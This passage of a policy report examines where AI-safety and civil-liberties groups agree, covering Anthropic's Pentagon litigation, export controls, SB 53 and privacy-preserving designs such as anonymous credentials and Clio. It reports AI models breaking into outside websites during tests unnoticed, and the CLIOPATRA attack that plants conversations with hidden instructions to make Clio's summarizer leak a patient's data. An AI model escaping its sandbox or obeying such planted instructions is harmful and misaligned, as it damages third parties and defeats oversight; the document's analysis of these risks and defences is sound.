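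The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it could not turn Claude off remotely. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They also rejected the free-speech claim. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

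Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about deliberate deception, such as sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, raises a similar concern about ordinary licensing terms.

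The two courts may each be partly right about the government's motives, because they reviewed different measures. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, which suggests that the demand was not aimed at Anthropic's opinions. But the Pentagon could have settled a disagreement over terms by ending the contract. Banning contractors from using Claude for unrelated work did not get the Pentagon better software, so the ban looks much more like punishment.

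The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable point about dependence on a supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected to the uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Voters can also replace a president who misuses surveillance, but they have no say in Anthropic's contracts. Elections are a safeguard only if voters learn of the misuse, however, and Guariglia told Congress that government secrecy prevents the public and lawmakers from knowing when AI models make mistakes.

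On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by November 20, but Morse expected it to grant the request because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling against the other sanctions remained in effect after the D.C. Circuit's decision (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

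### The June 2026 export controls

In June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export under American law, even inside the United States. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everybody, according to EFF.

Like the 2024 proposal for cloud customers, this rule about foreigners could have affected citizens too. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check every user's citizenship. Most American driver's licenses don't show citizenship, so many people would have needed a passport. The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic denied that its new identity checks were connected with the controls. According to Lin's order, by late August the government was talking with Anthropic about the use of Mythos in several sensitive areas.

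The administration's stated reason was that people could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had encouraged that fear by initially calling Mythos too dangerous for public release and limiting it to a few partners. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had already misused an earlier Claude model. These risks were a reason to restrict access early, while Anthropic still controlled the weights, and give software makers time to fix their products.

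EFF replied that finding flaws was "hardly a new feat" for a language model, that rivals were already catching up, and that the controls kept security teams from using the best tools. It also objected to the unequal treatment, since the government only encouraged other developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release.

EFF was right that others would catch up. By August OpenAI was offering vetted users GPT-5.6-Cyber. But that model's success at advanced hacking tasks suggests that EFF was too dismissive of the danger. The government could have tested the leading models on the same tasks and published enough of the results to show whether Anthropic's deserved special treatment.

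Even if they did, nationality was a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. Many of the programmers who maintain widely used software are foreign, and foreign hackers can pose as Americans. EFF also objected for reasons that did not depend on the facts about Mythos. It regards access to such tools as part of freedom of expression, and considers export controls especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards.

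### Opposition to overriding state laws

Both sides have also tried to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Would Reshape AI Regulation* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI.

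EFF urged Congress not to override stronger state laws, in the annual defense bill or elsewhere. It argued that a broad moratorium would favor "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposed a Senate proposal that would limit technology companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law.

That September the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the Future of Life Institute joined Public Knowledge, Common Cause and other groups in asking Senate leaders to let states go beyond any federal standard. EFF, the ACLU, CDT and EPIC did not join that request, and the two sides carried out much of this opposition separately.

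Safety groups want to keep state rules for developers of the most advanced models, while civil-liberties groups care more about state laws on privacy and discrimination. The House draft might divide them, because it would block state laws on development but not laws on use. It could suspend some of the rules that safety groups value while leaving states free to require the age checks that EFF opposes.

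### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is probably the best example of a state law that fits both sides' aims. It requires large developers to publish safety plans. Developers of the most advanced models must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies can comply without learning their users' names or searching their chats.

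The law also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Outsiders may have no way to learn that a published safety plan is inaccurate unless an employee reports it.

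Employees' warnings have already influenced Congress. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated Senate talks on an AI safety bill. The groups that approached Senate leaders in September also listed whistleblower protection as a measure that deserved attention.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than civil-liberties groups might want. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who discovered that a model was helping an agency track protesters would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct and so might not help if the tracking was lawful.

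### What EFF told lawmakers in September 2026

EFF made its clearest proposal to lawmakers on September 17, after AI models had broken into outside websites during tests. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) asked Congress to focus on the "immediate, demonstrated risks" from those incidents, and said new laws should close gaps in existing ones so that AI companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

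They named two ordinary precautions, stronger sandboxing and monitoring. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment. A developer testing a model's hacking ability can put copies of the target systems in it and block all internet access, so that a model that exceeds its task damages only the copies. Monitoring means recording what the model does and alerting somebody to anything unexpected. McKinney and Python wrote in November that developers had failed to notice most of the incidents until long afterwards. The Australian healthcare system's website was among those breached.

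Part of the evidence in EFF's September post comes from METR, an organization on the safety side that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that investigated the breach at Hugging Face. Both sides can therefore argue from the same account of the breach.

Monitoring a test need not affect anybody's privacy, because no customer is involved. When an AI agent is working for a customer, watching only the model is harder, because a record of the agent's actions may include the customer's emails and files. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to check the agent's commands automatically and by limiting when employees may read the rest of the record.

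### Where the agreement ends

These alliances are possible because the measures they support put duties on companies or limits on the government. Developers have to secure their tests and publish their plans, and the Pentagon has to respect its critics' rights, but users don't have to prove their identity to use a chatbot. The agreement weakens when a measure places requirements on users. For example, EFF defends Anthropic's refusal to spy for the Pentagon, but it has warned about collecting the kind of identity documents that Anthropic's own checks require.

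The two sides also disagree about dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. EFF complains of "doomsday AI scenarios dominating the news", whereas the safety groups that approached the Senate in September described the risks as catastrophic and possibly existential. A rule based on demonstrated risks usually follows a first incident. That delay was tolerable with the Hugging Face breach, from which developers learned what to fix, but a rule that followed an engineered epidemic would come far too late. EFF can answer that officials could use an undemonstrated danger to justify almost any restriction, and that the government badly exaggerated the dangers of encryption in the 1990s.

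Both sides can still support a sandboxing rule, since a secure sandbox would contain both a minor intrusion and a much more dangerous one. They would probably disagree about how strict to make it. A developer might satisfy EFF's standard of unreasonable risk by taking the precautions a careful company would take. Some safety groups would want to forbid the test unless the developer could show that the sandbox would hold.

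## Designs meant to satisfy both sides

A sandboxing rule avoids the dispute over users because it requires nothing of them. Other designs are based on the assumption that an AI company or a government needs to learn something about people, and are meant to reveal nothing more. Several of these designs already work, but the two sides have not necessarily agreed to them. A group that objects to identity checks because they are badly protected might accept a safer version, but a group that opposes the checks themselves has little reason to.

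### Structured transparency, 2020

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) called this aim "structured transparency" and set out a general theory of it in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency if it lets particular people learn particular facts for agreed purposes, and nothing else. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a guard check that a bag is safe without seeing what is in it.

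Three obstacles make it hard to share information for only one purpose. First, anyone who receives a copy can usually do what they like with it. Second, a useful fact often comes bundled with others. A doorman who only needs to know that a customer is over 18 also sees the name and address on her license, and she couldn't just cut out the birth date, because nobody would trust the piece on its own. Third, a watchdog appointed to prevent misuse has to see the information, and could misuse it too.

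The paper divides the task into five parts. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many conversations with a chatbot concern biological weapons.

- Input privacy means that the regulator gets the number without reading the conversations.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backward from the number to one person's conversation.
- Input verification lets the regulator confirm that the company supplied its real conversations.
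- Output verification lets the regulator confirm that the software counted correctly.
- Flow governance means that nobody can change the question later without the agreement of everyone entitled to a say.

Cryptographers had tools for all five by 2020, though some were slow. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, but even simple calculations take a lot of computing power.

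The tools can't determine which facts people ought to learn. A regulator could use them to count conversations about weapons or about a planned protest. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask of any supposedly ideal system, "ideal for whom?" Civil-liberties advocates' fear that governments will expand a surveillance power mostly concerns flow governance, or who controls how information is used. Cryptography can help a little by splitting a key among several organizations, so that none of them can change the question alone. But a legislature could still order all of them to cooperate.

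### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some designs protect most people's privacy by checking only those who take a rare and dangerous step. Someone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence must obtain the DNA, often from a company that makes it to order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, voluntarily compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and verify customers' identities. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that do both.

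Screening DNA orders can leak information. A manufacturer may not want an outside screening service to see a customer's secret drug research, and the service should not hand out a list of the most dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a system that biologists and cryptographers began to describe in 2020, checks orders without revealing them to its servers or revealing the list to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each with a random number. Several servers, each holding part of a secret key, turn the disguised pieces into fingerprints. The software then removes the disguise, and a database compares the resulting fingerprints with those of dangerous sequences.

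The manufacturer still knows the customer and the sequence, since it has to make the DNA, but people can ask a chatbot about viruses without proving their identity. The check on DNA orders also works whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all, so it covers cases that identity checks on chatbot users miss.

Screening DNA orders has gaps. Researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign known toxins, and screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of those most likely to work. Some laboratories also own machines that make short pieces of DNA, which would need the same check. Screening also doesn't address hacking, which requires no special material.

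### How a service could check people without identifying them

AI companies could also use cryptography to check their users. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been developing anonymous credentials, digital tokens that prove someone passed a check without revealing who they are. Suppose Ana wants to use an AI service that requires a passport check, but she doesn't want the service to know her name or the checker to know which services she uses. The checker, perhaps a bank or a government office, could sign a token for her without seeing it.

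The example below uses tiny numbers, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer has published the numbers 33 and 3 and has a secret signing number, 7.

1. Ana's phone picks a random token, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It cubes the disguise to get 8 and multiplies that by the token. The result is 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. Ana shows the issuer her passport, and her phone sends the disguised token, 7. The issuer records that Ana has received a credential. It signs the disguised token by raising it to the power of its secret number. Seven to the seventh power is 823,543, which leaves 28.
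3. Ana's phone divides 28 by the disguise, 2, and gets 14. This is a valid signature on the original token, 5.
4. Some weeks later, the phone shows the AI service the token, 5, and the signature, 14. The service cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5. That matches the token, so the issuer must have signed it.

The issuer saw Ana's passport and the numbers 7 and 28, while the AI service saw 5 and 14. They can't connect the two even if they compare records, because other tokens could have produced the same 7, such as a token of 10 with a disguise of 16. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token before signing. Without the scrambling, anyone could pick a number, cube it and present the result as a signed token.

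Suppose the service bans Ana for trying to design a weapon. If the issuer signs as many tokens as she likes, she can come back with a new one. If it signs only one, she has to show the same token everywhere, and services that compare records can follow her from site to site. A safety team wants to recognize Ana when she returns, but a privacy advocate wants nobody to be able to follow her.

An identifier that differs from service to service partly resolves this. Instead of getting a token to show, Ana's phone gets the issuer to sign a secret number, again without revealing the number. Suppose the secret is 6, the AI service's public number is 5 and a dating site's is 7. The phone raises each service's number to the sixth power and keeps the remainder after division by 23, so the AI service always receives 8 and the dating site always receives 4. The phone adds a zero-knowledge proof that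 it used a secret the issuer had signed. If Ana tries to open a second account with the AI service, her phone can only produce 8 again, and the service can refuse her. With numbers of realistic length, nobody could work out her secret or tell that the two identifiers belonged to the same person.

This would have made it harder for the Tumbler Ridge attacker to open a second ChatGPT account. But the identifier would not have given the police a name if OpenAI had decided to call them. A company also couldn't use it to warn competitors about a banned user, because that user has a different identifier with each company. Several companies could agree to share one public number for each user, which would let them enforce each other's bans but also combine everything that user did on all their services. Cryptography can support either arrangement, so people would have to choose between them.

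Lost phones cause a similar problem. If the issuer gives Ana a new secret, she escapes her ban. If the issuer keeps a copy of the old one, it can calculate her identifier for any service and trace her. Whatever the credential hides, the AI service can still read what Ana types, see her internet address and perhaps charge her credit card.

### Personhood credentials, 2024

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes dealing with fake accounts run by AI through a credential that proves its holder is a real person and nothing more. Each issuer gives a person at most one. Each service sees only its own identifier for the holder and cannot trace the holder elsewhere, even if it cooperates with the issuer.

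The paper's credentials relied on two things AI could not do in 2024: appear in person and forge advanced cryptography. A major advance in code-breaking could make forgery possible. The credentials limit how many people one person can pretend to be, but they do not detect text written by AI or stop their holders from lying. In 2017, for example, bots sent American regulators nearly 18 million comments on internet rules. Accepting only one comment per credential would have made that much harder.

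Adler and colleagues want several issuers of credentials. With only one, somebody who fell out with it might lose access to much of the internet. With too many, a banned user could keep returning under new credentials. With three, a banned user could return twice, and the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts would have needed at least 8,000 cooperating people, assuming one account per credential. That is a serious obstacle, though a company could pay people to lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire regularly to make lending harder.

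People could also attach a credential to an AI agent acting for them. A website would know that a real person was behind the agent, and could suspend that person if the agent misbehaved. Anyone the agent harmed would still need another way to find out whom to sue.

The paper presents the credentials partly as a defense of anonymity. It warns that websites overwhelmed by AI might otherwise demand legal names and link them to a complete record of what people do online. But a painless check is easier to require everywhere, and people who can't get a credential could then lose access to more of the internet. The 32 authors include Andrew Trask, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein and employees of OpenAI and Microsoft. They consulted civil-liberties groups about the risks, but that doesn't mean those groups or the authors' employers endorse the paper.

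### Summaries of what people ask chatbots

A company can also study how people use a chatbot without having employees read their conversations. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024). A Claude model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The model then describes each remaining cluster, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with résumés, but would not see any of the résumés.

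Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy with 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to do it regularly.

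Anthropic has used these summaries to make its safety systems more accurate. It found that its misuse detectors were wrongly flagging résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Correcting such mistakes benefits both sides because fewer innocent users come under suspicion. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. The pattern was obvious across many accounts, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

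However, when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops two privacy protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized employees can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic tells users that Clio works with broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior", but limits the accompanying privacy assurance to particular purposes, which a user could easily miss. Even the safety version is a poor way to find one dangerous person, because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it could not replace the detectors and reviewers that OpenAI used in the Tumbler Ridge case.

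*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that makes Clio reveal a particular person's private information. An attacker who knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom plants conversations that resemble hers. If Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49, so that the patient's own conversation brings the cluster to 50. The planted text also contains hidden instructions telling the summarizing model to include her disease. On a copy of Clio with invented medical conversations, the attack revealed the patient's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and what it revealed was almost always correct. It succeeded less often when Clio analyzed more conversations at once.

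By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic reported that METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford had each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only summaries that Anthropic's staff had reviewed. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the specialists could not identify anyone, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The company plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

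The two papers disagree about whether the planting attack is practical. Anthropic considers it possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the company samples conversations at random and publishes the dates only afterward. If it sampled 250,000 of 100 million conversations, to use invented numbers, an attacker would have to plant about 19,600 to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's own conversation would be there only one time in 400. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher or an acquaintance might know a study's details in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not test this. They are right about the audit, but the sampling still protects most people very well.

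Some prefer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which adds enough random variation that a published result would look nearly the same with or without any one person's data. The Urania system offers such guarantees. Tamkin and colleagues thought guarantees of this kind would be hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. Because they conceal each person's data, they would also conceal the activity of an attacker working alone.

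Summarizing one dataset carefully does not protect people in another. Northeastern University (2026) reported that a researcher had identified a scientist from interviews Anthropic had published, with some success within a day of their release. Those interviews came from a different tool, and Anthropic had released the answers themselves instead of summaries. The company replied that the participants knew their answers would be public.

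### Location checks that companies run, 2025 to 2026

Under the March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, companies, rather than the government, would have to show that their chips are in permitted places, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*.

A company could keep a map of sensitive sites out of government files by reporting only that none of its chips in Malaysia had gone to China, and keeping the addresses to itself. But it would then be vouching for customers it profits from selling to. An independent auditor could check the chips' signed replies without passing the details on, which is roughly what Trask and colleagues mean by output verification.

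The bill does not require shutdown switches. Supporters quoted by AI Frontiers compared location checks to those on an iPhone, which can also be disabled remotely if stolen. The comparison is fair for location but less so for shutdown, because a phone's owner decides when to disable it, while a data center's owner would have to trust a manufacturer or a government with that decision.

### The EU's age-verification app, 2025 to 2026

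The European Union is trying to put anonymous credentials into everyday use. In July 2025 the European Commission published a blueprint for an app that proves a user's age and nothing else. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain began adapting it for national use. A second version in October let people set it up with a passport or identity card. Governments can translate the app but cannot change its privacy features. On April 15, 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called it "technically ready", according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders unveil privacy-focused app to tackle age checks and online risks*.

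The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* describes an app to which a user proves her age once, and which then shows websites only that she is over the age limit. The blueprint promises that websites do not learn her birth date and that nobody can use the app to link her visits to different sites. Parents would get a stronger check than a birth date typed in by a child, and adults would not have to send a passport scan to every site they use.

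The EU's age-verification app was designed for services such as pornography sites, but in September the EU announced plans to use it to keep children under 13 off social media, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*). Eventually, the EU's digital identity wallet, which can also hold passports and driver's licenses, would carry out the checks.

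EFF reported in August that only a demonstration version of the app had zero-knowledge proofs switched on, and that the version available to ordinary users did not yet. This matters because a signed proof of age usually contains unique values. If the app shows the signed proof itself, an issuer and a website could compare those values and identify the user. A security researcher also built a browser extension that got the app to accept the same proof of adulthood repeatedly. Another researcher, Paul Moore, claimed to have broken into a public version in under two minutes, according to Kolas.

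Engineers can turn on the missing feature and fix such flaws, but reuse is hard to prevent completely. A website that cannot tell one adult's proofs from another's cannot detect a hundred children borrowing the same adult's phone. Giving each user a fixed identifier on each website would reveal the sharing, but it would also let the website recognize users every time they returned, making them less anonymous than the Commission promises.

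EFF also warns that an issuer could track every use of a credential, and that a government could pressure it to cut somebody off. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, replies that EFF is criticizing bad designs, and that in a good one the issuer never learns where people use their proofs. The association is right that tracking is avoidable, since the issuer in Ana's case learns nothing when she signs up. Outside engineers could check whether the EU's app allows tracking by examining what it sends and to whom. The risk of being cut off is harder to remove through design, because somebody has to decide who receives a credential and when to renew it. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi of the browser company Brave, raises similar concerns about exclusion and central control.

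Some objections from EFF and security researchers would remain even if the Commission fixed every flaw in its app. In a July 2025 post, EFF called zero-knowledge proofs "a great tool" for sharing less data, but said they do not stop a website from asking for more than it needs or from recording internet addresses. It also said that people who now show a physical ID two or three times a week might have to prove their age to several websites every day. EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* opposes every compulsory age check on the grounds that adults should not need permission to read lawful material. More than 400 security researchers signed a letter arguing that age checks would do more harm than good even if their designers took care over privacy.

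### Chatbots on sealed hardware

Sealed hardware lets a company run a chatbot without being able to read users' conversations. The main component is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory with keys the computer's owner does not have. Trask and colleagues listed it among their tools in 2020.

Before sending a message, the user's phone checks which software the enclave is running. The chip calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. If the fingerprint matches a version that outside experts have been able to inspect, the phone encrypts the message so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The model generates a reply inside the enclave, which encrypts the reply and then erases the conversation.

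Apple announced a system of this kind for its AI features in June 2024 and published the software so researchers could check it. WhatsApp followed in 2025 with a service that summarizes unread messages. In December 2025 Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of Signal, launched Confer, a general chatbot built on the same principle.

Sealed hardware gives users nearly the privacy of running a model on their own computer, without buying the hardware themselves. But they have to trust the chip's design. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from leading enclaves using less than $1,000 of equipment. The company running the chatbot has that access, so for now sealed hardware protects users much better against a curious employee or a court order than against a company determined to cheat.

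On a properly sealed system, nobody can review a flagged conversation, search old chats after an attack or look for patterns across accounts. Police couldn't read the chats even with a warrant. EFF wants companies to monitor their models instead of their users, but a company with a sealed system would also have trouble noticing that its own model was encouraging a violent user.

Some safeguards still work. The model can refuse a request or display a crisis number, and a detector inside the enclave can end a conversation. The enclave could also report that an account had broken the weapons rule three times, without revealing what the user wrote. Combined with an anonymous credential, this would let a company ban a user without identifying them or reading their conversations. False positives are a problem because no employee could check whether the user was planning a murder or writing a thriller,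 unless the user chose to release the conversation as part of an appeal. An automatic ban might be acceptable under these conditions, but an automatic call to the police would be much harder to justify.

Users could inspect the published software to see what it reports, and especially whether it sends whole conversations to the police, which would amount to client-side scanning in a different place.

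### Which organizations have accepted the designs

The table lists positions that organizations have published or shown by using a design. "None recorded" marks silence, which is not consent.

| Design | Support or use | Opposition or criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Structured transparency | None recorded from organizations; researchers at OpenMined and the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed it | None recorded |
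| DNA-order screening | International Gene Synthesis Consortium; Trump administration | None recorded |
| Personhood credentials | None recorded from organizations; some authors worked at OpenAI and Microsoft | None recorded; EFF's posts on zero-knowledge proofs concern age checks |
| Summaries by Clio | Anthropic runs it; METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford have used its results | None recorded from organizations; Annamalai and colleagues dispute its privacy protection |
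| Chip location checks with no required shutdown switch | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; House Foreign Affairs Committee | Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association oppose compulsory checks |
| EU age-verification app | European Commission; Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain are adapting it | EFF |
| Zero-knowledge age checks in general | Age Verification Providers Association | EFF opposes them where the law makes age checks compulsory |
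| AI services on sealed hardware | Apple, WhatsApp and Confer run them | None recorded |
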